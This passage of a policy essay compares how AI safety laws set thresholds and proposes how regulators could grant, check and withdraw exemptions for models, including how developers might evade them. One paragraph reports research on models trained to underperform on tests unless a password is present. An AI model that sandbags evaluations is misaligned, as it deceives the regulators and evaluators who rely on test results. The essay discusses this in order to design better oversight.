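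Utah considered a bill with the same two thresholds, plus one based on users. HB 286 would have required large frontier developers to publish a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access. The White House called the bill "unfixable" in a letter to the state senate's majority leader, and the bill died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its user threshold was better designed than the one in H.R. 8094 because it triggered a duty concerning the people the chatbot reached. Although having more users doesn't make a model better at designing weapons, it does mean the model may be talking to more children.

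China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative services to the public in China. Organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures suit a government worried about what the public reads, but they are a poor test of physical danger. They wouldn't cover a company that used a model in-house to attack networks, although other laws would still forbid the attack.

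### What the thresholds measure

Compute is popular with legislators because a developer can estimate it before training begins, using a simple rule:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A compute threshold can miss capable models. DeepSeek's V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the same rule comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of Europe's threshold for systemic risk and a thirtieth of the American one, yet V3 was among the strongest open-weight models when it came out in December 2024. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with less computing, so the models that a fixed threshold exempts become more capable each year.

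Regulators can correct this only if they have the power to lower the threshold. The European Commission has this power, and H.R. 8094 would let the FTC "update" its figure in either direction. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department only raise the threshold. The Office of Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the department would calibrate increases to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. But if efficiency gains make a dangerous ability achievable with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, raising the threshold will move it further from the developers whose models have that ability.

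User numbers measure reach better for closed models than for open ones. A developer that hosts its model knows how many people use it. The developer of an open-weight model can count downloads at best, and one download might serve a single hobbyist or a company with two million customers. H.R. 8094 counts people who use a model through other companies' products, but the developer of a downloadable model often has no way of knowing about them, so the model could pass 10 million users without anyone noticing.

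Revenue thresholds protect small companies from costs they can't afford. They also favour developers that give their models away, since a company that publishes its weights will usually earn less from them than one that sells access. Under SB 53, a laboratory with a dangerous open-weight model and $300 million in revenue would not have to publish a safety framework, while a laboratory selling a safer closed model of the same size might have to. Meta doesn't benefit because its advertising revenue puts it far above the threshold. The FRONTIER Act reduces the problem by setting a much lower revenue threshold for its middle tier and adding a spending test, which a company can't avoid by giving its model away.

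A capability threshold comes closest to measuring danger, but someone has to test a model to know whether it meets the threshold. The executive order leaves that to the government, while H.R. 8094 would have the developer initially judge whether its model performed well enough at dangerous tasks. Compute and user numbers are poor measures of danger, but they are much harder to dispute.

### Four models under six rules

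Four invented models show how the rules differ.

- A hospital's closed model drafts discharge letters for its staff. It has 3 billion parameters and trained only on 20 billion tokens of the hospital's own notes, which took about 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations.
- A closed chatbot of modest ability has 30 million monthly users, some of them in Europe and China. Its 30 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens imply 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and its developer earns $200 million a year.
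- A large AI company uses a closed frontier model only in-house, to help with its research. Training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the company has $10 billion in annual revenue and spent $20 billion on AI in the past three years.
- An open-weight frontier model took the same computing to train and can break into poorly defended networks. Its developer keeps the training data private, earns $300 million a year and spent $2 billion on AI over three years.

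The table shows the safety duties each organisation would have if the two bills become law as introduced, the White House framework remains as Axios described it in August, and each government has jurisdiction over the organisations.

| Rule | Hospital's closed model | Closed chatbot | Closed model used in-house | Open-weight frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework | None | None, because it is not state-of-the-art | None, because there is no release to review | None, because open models are exempt |
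| H.R. 8094 | Probably none | Disclosure, because of its user numbers | Probably none | Disclosure, unless it counts as "fully open-source" |
| FRONTIER Act | None | None | Safety framework, audits, risk summaries and licensed assessment | Report on release, safety framework and audits |
| EU AI Act | None as a general-purpose model | Documentation, copyright policy and data summary | None if the use is purely internal | Those of the chatbot, plus testing, risk reduction and incident reports |
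| California SB 53 | None | None | Safety framework, risk summaries and incident reports | Report on release and incident reports |
| China's interim measures | None | Security assessment and registration, if it could sway opinion | None | Duties for anyone who offers it to the public as a service |

The rules for general-purpose models rightly don't cover the hospital's model, because it is too small and specialised to count as one and the hospital doesn't offer it to anyone else. If the hospital had adapted a large open-weight model, it could be less clear whether the rules applied, because the adapted model might keep general abilities the hospital never used.

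Of the six rules, probably only the FRONTIER Act and California's law would cover the in-house frontier model, even though the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model. This gap exists because many of the rules apply only once a developer offers its model to other people, whether openly or not.

The White House framework would not apply to any of the four models. It was designed for closed frontier models about to go on sale, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 would have been a typical case.

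Under H.R. 8094, both the chatbot and the open-weight frontier model in the table would probably have to make disclosures. If the frontier model's developer also published its training data and code, the model would count as "fully open-source" and be exempt, even though it could still break into networks. The developer of the harmless chatbot would still have to file reports.

Europe has a milder version of the same problem. The closed chatbot, trained with 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, needs technical documentation, while an open model trained with 9 × 10²⁴, which may be much more capable, does not. The exemption for open models ends at 10²⁵ operations, the point at which the law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk.

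### Whether openness should excuse a model

The best argument for exempting fully open models is that much of the information is already public. Requiring a company to describe its training data achieves little when anyone can download the data. This argument applies fairly well to H.R. 8094, which is about disclosure, but it covers only some of the bill's requirements. People can't learn from published data and weights how the model performed in a test on biological weapons or whom to contact when something goes wrong. Outsiders could run the test themselves, but they might lack the money or expertise, and the model would already be available to download.

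H.R. 8094 covers nonprofits, so without the exemption a university group whose free model became popular could bear the cost of the same disclosures as a company with billions in revenue. Some duties, such as monitoring incidents, also require control that the group would no longer have. People who fear dependence on a few closed suppliers may see the exemption as an easy way to encourage alternatives.

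These are good reasons to excuse an open model from particular duties, but weak ones for excusing a dangerous model from testing before release. Nobody can recall a published model, so testing before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one of the same ability. Amodei's proposal to test sufficiently capable models of both kinds is consistent with this reasoning, as is the European rule for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

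The exemption could also encourage a developer to publish a dangerous model to escape regulation. This danger is probably small under H.R. 8094, because preparing disclosures costs far less than a company would lose by giving away a model that took hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The incentive would be stronger if the same exemption applied to expensive duties, such as continuing assessment by a licensed body or liability for attacks. It would also be stronger for a developer that had already decided to publish its weights and needed only to add the training data and code.

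The chatbot's developer has less to complain about than it looks from the comparison, because even rare mistakes affect many people when a chatbot has 30 million users. If each user asked one medical question a month and one answer in 1,000 was dangerously wrong, 30,000 people would get a dangerous answer every month. Most of them would be the developer's own customers, so the harm is largely outside general public risk, but it is still a good reason to publish how the chatbot performs on medical questions. The developer can fairly complain that the developer of a fully open chatbot with the same audience and error rate would not have to publish anything.

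Legislators could fix this by deciding which duties openness makes unnecessary. An open developer that has published its training data would not have to summarize it for the regulator, but would still have to report its test results like any other developer. Above a set level of capability, it would also have to test the model before releasing it. A university group with a small model would have few duties. A developer that had spent $100 million on training would have to spend perhaps another $200,000 on a safety assessment, or 0.2% of its training budget.

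## How an exemption would be granted, checked and withdrawn

Existing laws contain many of the provisions needed to exempt harmless closed models from safety duties such as testing, disclosure and reporting, but no single law contains them all. A government that wanted to grant such exemptions would have to combine these provisions and add some of its own. If it also required developers to publish weights, it could use much the same procedure to decide who may keep a model closed.

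### From the first sort to an appeal

Suppose a company with 12 employees has built a closed coding assistant. The model has 10 billion parameters, and training it on 5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²³ operations. It suggests the next few lines while a programmer types, but can't run code or access the internet. About 20,000 programmers use it through the company's servers.

A first sort would use numbers the company already knows, such as training compute, users and revenue. Europe and California already sort models or developers this way, and the assistant is far below their compute thresholds for the most capable models. The sort should also consider whether the model can act on other computers, whether the company adapted it from a larger one, and whether it was trained on material about weapons or network attacks. No current threshold covers these questions.

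The company would then file a declaration. This could be a two-page document, signed by a director, covering the model's origin, training compute, tools, users and test results. European law will soon require something similar of companies whose AI systems are used in sensitive areas such as recruitment and credit. From December 2027, a company may treat such a system as not high-risk if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the company must first document its reasoning and register the system, and it can't use this exception for a system that profiles people. No major law requires a declaration just because a model is below a compute threshold.

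Officials would review the declaration by a deadline. The AI Act sets no deadline for the European Commission to answer a provider that argues its large model is harmless. The White House's voluntary review lasts up to 30 days, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that companies were told to submit models as close to launch as possible, which leaves little time to fix anything. A better rule would give officials 30 days from the declaration, and another 30 if they asked for a specific test.

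Officials could grant the exemption, grant it with conditions or refuse it. The EU's AI Office can already accept binding commitments from companies whose systems it supervises, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. Requiring renewal would mostly be new, because current thresholds exempt a model for as long as it stays below them. An exemption could instead expire after two years unless the developer signed a statement that nothing important had changed.

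The Commission can already designate models below its compute threshold, which works much like withdrawing an exemption. Since August 2026 it has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Except in an emergency, a regulator withdrawing an exemption should give its reasons and allow the developer perhaps two weeks to reply.

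A provider that the Commission has designated as posing systemic risk can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. Both routes are slow for a company with 12 employees. A separate panel could decide appeals within 30 days, and the exemption could stay in force during the appeal unless officials showed that keeping it risked serious harm.

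### Three ways to start

A government could exempt models automatically below a line, let developers certify their own models, or require approval before release.

| | Automatic exemption | Self-certification | Prior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | The government must show that a model below the line is dangerous | The developer must have evidence when it signs, and the government must prove a statement false to punish it | The developer must show that its model is harmless |
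| If the regulator is silent | The exemption stands | The exemption begins when the developer files | The law must say whether silence means yes or no |
| Cost to a small developer | Almost nothing | Staff time and a few tests | Tests, perhaps a fee, and the wait |

Automatic exemption suits models that could hardly be dangerous, such as a small model trained from scratch on dentists' notes. But nobody checks the exempt models, so a badly set threshold may go unnoticed until one of them causes harm.

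Self-certification gives the regulator a signed statement to check. California already bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But a developer that never ran a test can truthfully say it knows of no danger, so the law should also penalise signing without running the required tests.

The penalty has to exceed what a developer saves by cheating. Legal 500 notes that the EU caps fines on small companies at the lower of a fixed amount and a percentage of turnover. If those were €15 million and 3%, a company with €2 million in turnover could be fined at most €60,000, much less than the price of a $200,000 safety assessment. Losing the exemption, or making the director who signed personally liable, would deter such a company better than the fine.

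Prior approval is the safest of the three if the regulator is competent and quick. If the coding company spends $150,000 a month, a 30-day wait costs it almost as much as the assessment. Adam Thierer, the analyst who supports right-to-compute laws, told Nolan that even the White House's voluntary review was becoming a "de facto licensing regime".

If applications are refused when the regulator doesn't answer in time, an understaffed regulator can keep a harmless model off the market without giving a reason. Approving unanswered applications instead can let a dangerous model through without review. American drug law takes the second approach to human trials of new drugs. A company may start a trial 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency objects, and the agency can stop the trial later.

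If the regulator does not answer an application in time, most closed models could reasonably count as approved, because the regulator can still stop a hosted model later. But the application should count as refused if the initial screening suggests the model has a catastrophic ability, or if the developer plans to publish the weights of a potentially dangerous model.

### Conditions that protect the developer's secrets

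A regulator can monitor an exempt model without making its developer reveal much to competitors. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers publish much of their documentation but leave out details such as security vulnerabilities, especially if auditors can see those details. A register of exempt models could likewise publish each model's name, purpose and developer, while showing only the regulator its training compute, its origin and the sectors that use it.

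The developer should also keep a copy of every version it releases, with the test results, for several years. The coding company could do this cheaply, since 10 billion parameters take up about 20 gigabytes. Keeping every customer's prompts would be far more intrusive, so the company could keep only usage totals and the sessions its safety systems had flagged.

Current laws require incident reports mainly from developers of the largest models. An exempt developer could have a narrower duty, to report within 72 hours when its model seriously harms an outsider or does something the declaration said it couldn't do. The second kind of incident matters even if nobody is hurt, because it means the reason for the exemption may have been wrong.

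Auditors would need the right to test the model on the developer's machines, with or without notice. The AI Office can demand information from companies under its supervision, inspect them, and charge them up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues, according to Mondaq. In October 2026 the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, to questions about their safety and security measures, as Arab 48 reports in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission had not named the companies, and being questioned did not imply that they had broken the law. A regulator can question exempt developers routinely in the same way, without damaging their reputations.

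Employees may be the first to know that a declaration is false. California protects some safety employees at frontier developers when they report catastrophic risks, and European whistleblower law covers breaches of the AI Act. These protections are weaker in a company with 12 employees, where everyone can guess who complained. An exemption could therefore require the developer to let staff contact the regulator directly, regardless of any confidentiality agreement. If the company fired someone within a year of a report, it would have to prove that it had another reason.

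### How a coding assistant loses its exemption

The company certifies its assistant and receives the exemption. Six months later, it adds tools that let the assistant run commands, install software, search the web and keep trying until a task is finished. The weights haven't changed, and the company has used no more training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that much of a system's ability can come from such additions, and that current compute thresholds don't count them.

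The declaration said that the assistant couldn't run code, so the company has to test it again. In a simulated attack, the assistant breaks into one machine but can't reach the rest of the network. The regulator keeps the exemption on the condition that the assistant asks the user before running any command outside the current project.

Over the next year the assistant grows from 20,000 users to 2 million. It is no better at hacking than before, so the regulator would learn little from another hacking test. But if it often writes code with the same security flaw, that flaw may now be in thousands of products. A criminal who took over the company's servers could also try to run commands on 2 million computers. The regulator asks for a review of the assistant's code and the company's own security, which the company passes after some repairs.

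The company then trains the model on another trillion tokens, including security fixes and the outputs of a more capable model. This takes 6 × 10²² operations, or 20% of the original training compute. In the next test, the assistant takes over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, so the regulator withdraws the exemption.

The company can still keep its weights private and sell the assistant, but it now has to complete a full safety assessment, strengthen its safeguards and report regularly. Because it hosts the model, it can move customers back to the previous version while it does this.

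A percentage increase in training compute is a convenient trigger for retesting. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that 14.4% more training compute reduces a language model's prediction error by about 2%, roughly the smallest statistically significant improvement. They round the 14.4% up to 15% and propose that fine-tuning should count towards a national compute threshold once it adds that much compute.

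The 15% figure works less well for a small developer. Pistillo and Villalobos say that 15% of a run of 10²⁶ operations costs over $15 million, which only large organisations can afford. At the same price per operation, 15% of the coding assistant's training costs about $45,000, so a full assessment would cost several times as much as the training that triggered it. Small developers would need a shorter test of what had changed.

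The 15% trigger can also miss dangerous changes, because a model may learn a narrow skill with little effect on its average performance. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a training method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. Training on attack methods should therefore trigger a test however little compute it uses.

| Change | What the developer should check |
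|---|---|
| New tools, internet access or more freedom to act without approval | What the model can do with them |
| Further training that adds up to 15% of the original compute since the last test | General ability and the main dangers |
| Any training on attacks or weapons, or on a more capable model's outputs | The abilities the model could have gained |
| Ten times as much computing per task | The hardest tests, at the new setting |
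| Ten times as many users, or a first use in critical services such as hospitals | The harm from errors and the security of the servers |
| Weaker safeguards, or a plan to publish the weights | The model with its safeguards removed |
| A serious incident | Whatever the incident called into question |

No list will cover every change. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) suggests a broader test of whether the safety case still covers the modified model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The coding assistant's safety case depended partly on its inability to run code, so the case no longer held once the company added tools. A general test catches unforeseen changes but makes it harder for developers to predict which changes will count, and the paper proposes combining general and specific criteria.

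The paper also warns that new duties burden small companies most and could strengthen the dominant ones. A company that adapts someone else's model should be able to add to the original documentation instead of starting again, but it needs the original developer's cooperation to do so. The EU's 2026 amendments specify what information and help a provider must give a company that becomes responsible for a high-risk system built on the provider's work.

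### Staying below the line

Developers may look for ways to keep an exemption that their models no longer deserve. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines how companies could obey the wording of the EU AI Act while defeating its purpose. A company might try to place its product outside the Act, fit it into an exemption, or move it into a category with lighter duties. The paper cites estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs.

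Yew and colleagues found little documentation of companies doing this, partly because the Act was new, so they rely mostly on reasoning and on precedents from other industries. For example, when the EU regulated genetically modified crops, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that the rules didn't cover.

French employers take on many extra legal duties when they reach 50 employees, and *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found that an unusually large number of firms stay just below that size. An AI developer could similarly cut a planned training run from 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations to 9.9 × 10²⁵. The model would lose very little ability, and the developer would avoid every duty that begins at 10²⁶.

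Phasing in the duties would give developers less reason to stay just below a threshold. A developer might have to file a declaration at 3 × 10²⁵ operations, run basic tests at 6 × 10²⁵ and complete a full assessment at 10²⁶. More developers would have paperwork, though at this scale they could easily afford it. Allowing the regulator to cover a dangerous model below the threshold also helps, but it makes the rules less predictable for honest developers.

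A developer could also stop below the threshold and call the rest of the training "fine-tuning". A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then fine-tuned with 2 × 10²⁵ has used more than 10²⁶ in total. The EU's threshold is cumulative and probably counts both stages, but a 2023 American order, since revoked, didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted. The 15% rule would count the fine-tuning in this example, which used 22% as many operations as the original training, but not most of the more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama that Pistillo and Villalobos found on Hugging Face. Large developers would have to keep records of every stage.

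### Splitting a training run or a company

Dividing a training run among several cloud providers doesn't reduce its total compute, so a developer that does this to hide the total is breaking the law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting a bank deposit to avoid money-laundering checks. A divided run is hard to detect because its parts need to communicate only occasionally. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet on computers that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Each cloud provider would see a customer using a modest amount of compute, so discovering the whole run would probably require providers to share information.

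*The Closing Window* (2026) considers stronger responses, including limits on the memory or size of unmonitored computer clusters, checks on suspicious internet traffic, and the use of intelligence agencies. These are hard to justify for an ordinary exemption scheme because they would be intrusive, and a skilled adversary might still get around the traffic checks. A company that sells its model openly can instead sign a statement of its total compute and keep its cloud bills for an auditor to check.

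A company could instead divide itself to stay under a revenue threshold, for instance by putting the model in a subsidiary with few sales. California largely prevents this by counting affiliated companies' revenue together. This rule requires some legal work to establish which companies control which others, and a start-up with a large corporate owner may lose relief that it could have used.

Companies in a supply chain can also pass responsibility to one another. Yew and colleagues suggest that a business might change a model's behaviour through standing instructions instead of fine-tuning, then argue that it hasn't modified the model substantially. A developer might define its product's intended use so narrowly that customers become responsible for any other use. A regulator could prevent both by judging each product by what it does and how the company markets it, though this takes more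 staff time than checking a contract.

The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines partly do this. According to Legal 500, restrictive terms of use won't keep a product out of the high-risk category if its marketing promotes high-risk uses. Putting a person in the decision process won't be enough either, which weakens another tactic Yew and colleagues describe. The guidelines were not final in November.

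### Getting more from little counted compute

Distillation lets a developer benefit from computing that someone else has done. Pistillo and Villalobos report that Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. They suggest that regulators allow for up to a tenfold saving when they count a distilled model's compute. A model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train could then count as 2 × 10²⁶ and lose its exemption if the threshold were 10²⁶.

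They propose smaller adjustments for model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting again. They estimate that expansion saves 20% to 76% of the compute. At a saving of 40%, a model that took 6 × 10²⁵ operations would count as having taken 10²⁶.

These multipliers would catch some harmless models, because developers also use distillation to make narrow products cheaper to run. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure such savings. It might be fairer to make the developer name the models it distilled and then to test the new model, although a developer that had distilled a competitor's model without permission would have a strong reason to lie.

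A model can also gain ability after training if its developer uses more compute on each task, for example by having it try many solutions and choose the best. Ansari finds that none of the three compute-based regimes he compares counts this extra compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute per answer can replace about 99% of the training compute. An ability that would normally take 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴.

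The developer would pay for the extra computing with every answer. An answer that normally cost one cent would cost between $1 and $10. That is too expensive for most chatbots, but a criminal looking for one valuable software flaw could easily afford it. Pistillo and Villalobos would count the extra computing towards the threshold. Monitoring how much computing each request uses would intrude on users' privacy, so a regulator might prefer to test the model at the highest setting the developer offers or uses in-house.

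Even then, a fixed threshold would go out of date, because training methods also improve. A regulator could review the threshold every year and test a sample of exempt models just below it. If several were dangerous, the threshold would be too high. The regulator would have to pay for the tests, and developers would be less certain about their future duties. Ansari also considers more direct controls on how people use models. Of the 20 he examines, 15 have a technical basis in commercial products, but he rates none as adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

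### Choosing the test or the label

When an exemption depends on test results, a developer has a reason to choose tests on which its model does badly. Yew and colleagues call this "benchmark shopping". They also cite research showing that a developer can train a model to underperform on a test unless the prompt contains a password, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions only during official tests. Independent evaluators could prevent benchmark shopping by choosing their own tests. To detect deliberate underperformance, they would need deeper access to the model, which would cost more, and they might still miss it.

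A developer that wants an exemption for open models may call a release "open" while withholding important parts of it or restricting its use. It might also publish a model that hardly anyone can afford to run. Yew and colleagues want technical standards to specify what a developer must release and under what licence. Developers would have to spend more on documentation, and the standards would take time to write and need regular updating.

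### Opening a model in steps

Some proposals make each step towards open release depend on evidence of safety. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose letting developers keep publishing most models freely. A powerful model that exceeded a safety threshold might be available only in a sandbox, a controlled environment where researchers can use it without getting its weights. Approved researchers could also download some restricted models, under arrangements like UK Biobank's for medical data. The public would get these models' weights only once credible evidence showed that the risks were manageable.

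Barrett and colleagues would have developers check the risks before each major stage of development as well as before release. Under their voluntary guidance, the developer would decide at each point whether to proceed, using risk limits it had set in advance. Özcan and colleagues, by contrast, want AI safety institutes to help create common standards. The earlier checks could catch a dangerous model meant only for in-house use, which a system concerned with open release might miss.

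Both approaches take money and staff. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that restricted access requires continuing investment, monitoring and infrastructure, which a large company can afford more easily than a university group can. They also accept that some future models may never be safe enough to publish.

Safe use at one stage of release is only partial evidence that the next stage will be safe. A hosted model's good record may depend on filters that users could remove once the model is published, so before publishing it the developer should test a copy it has deliberately made harmful, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Releases that are harder to undo should also require stronger evidence. A developer can close a sandbox in minutes, but it can't be sure of recovering every copy that researchers have downloaded.

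Neither proposal would force a developer to take the next step, so the developer of a harmless model could keep it closed. If a government made publication compulsory once a model had passed its tests, developers would have to publish their harmless models, unless those models qualified for an openness exemption on grounds other than harmlessness.
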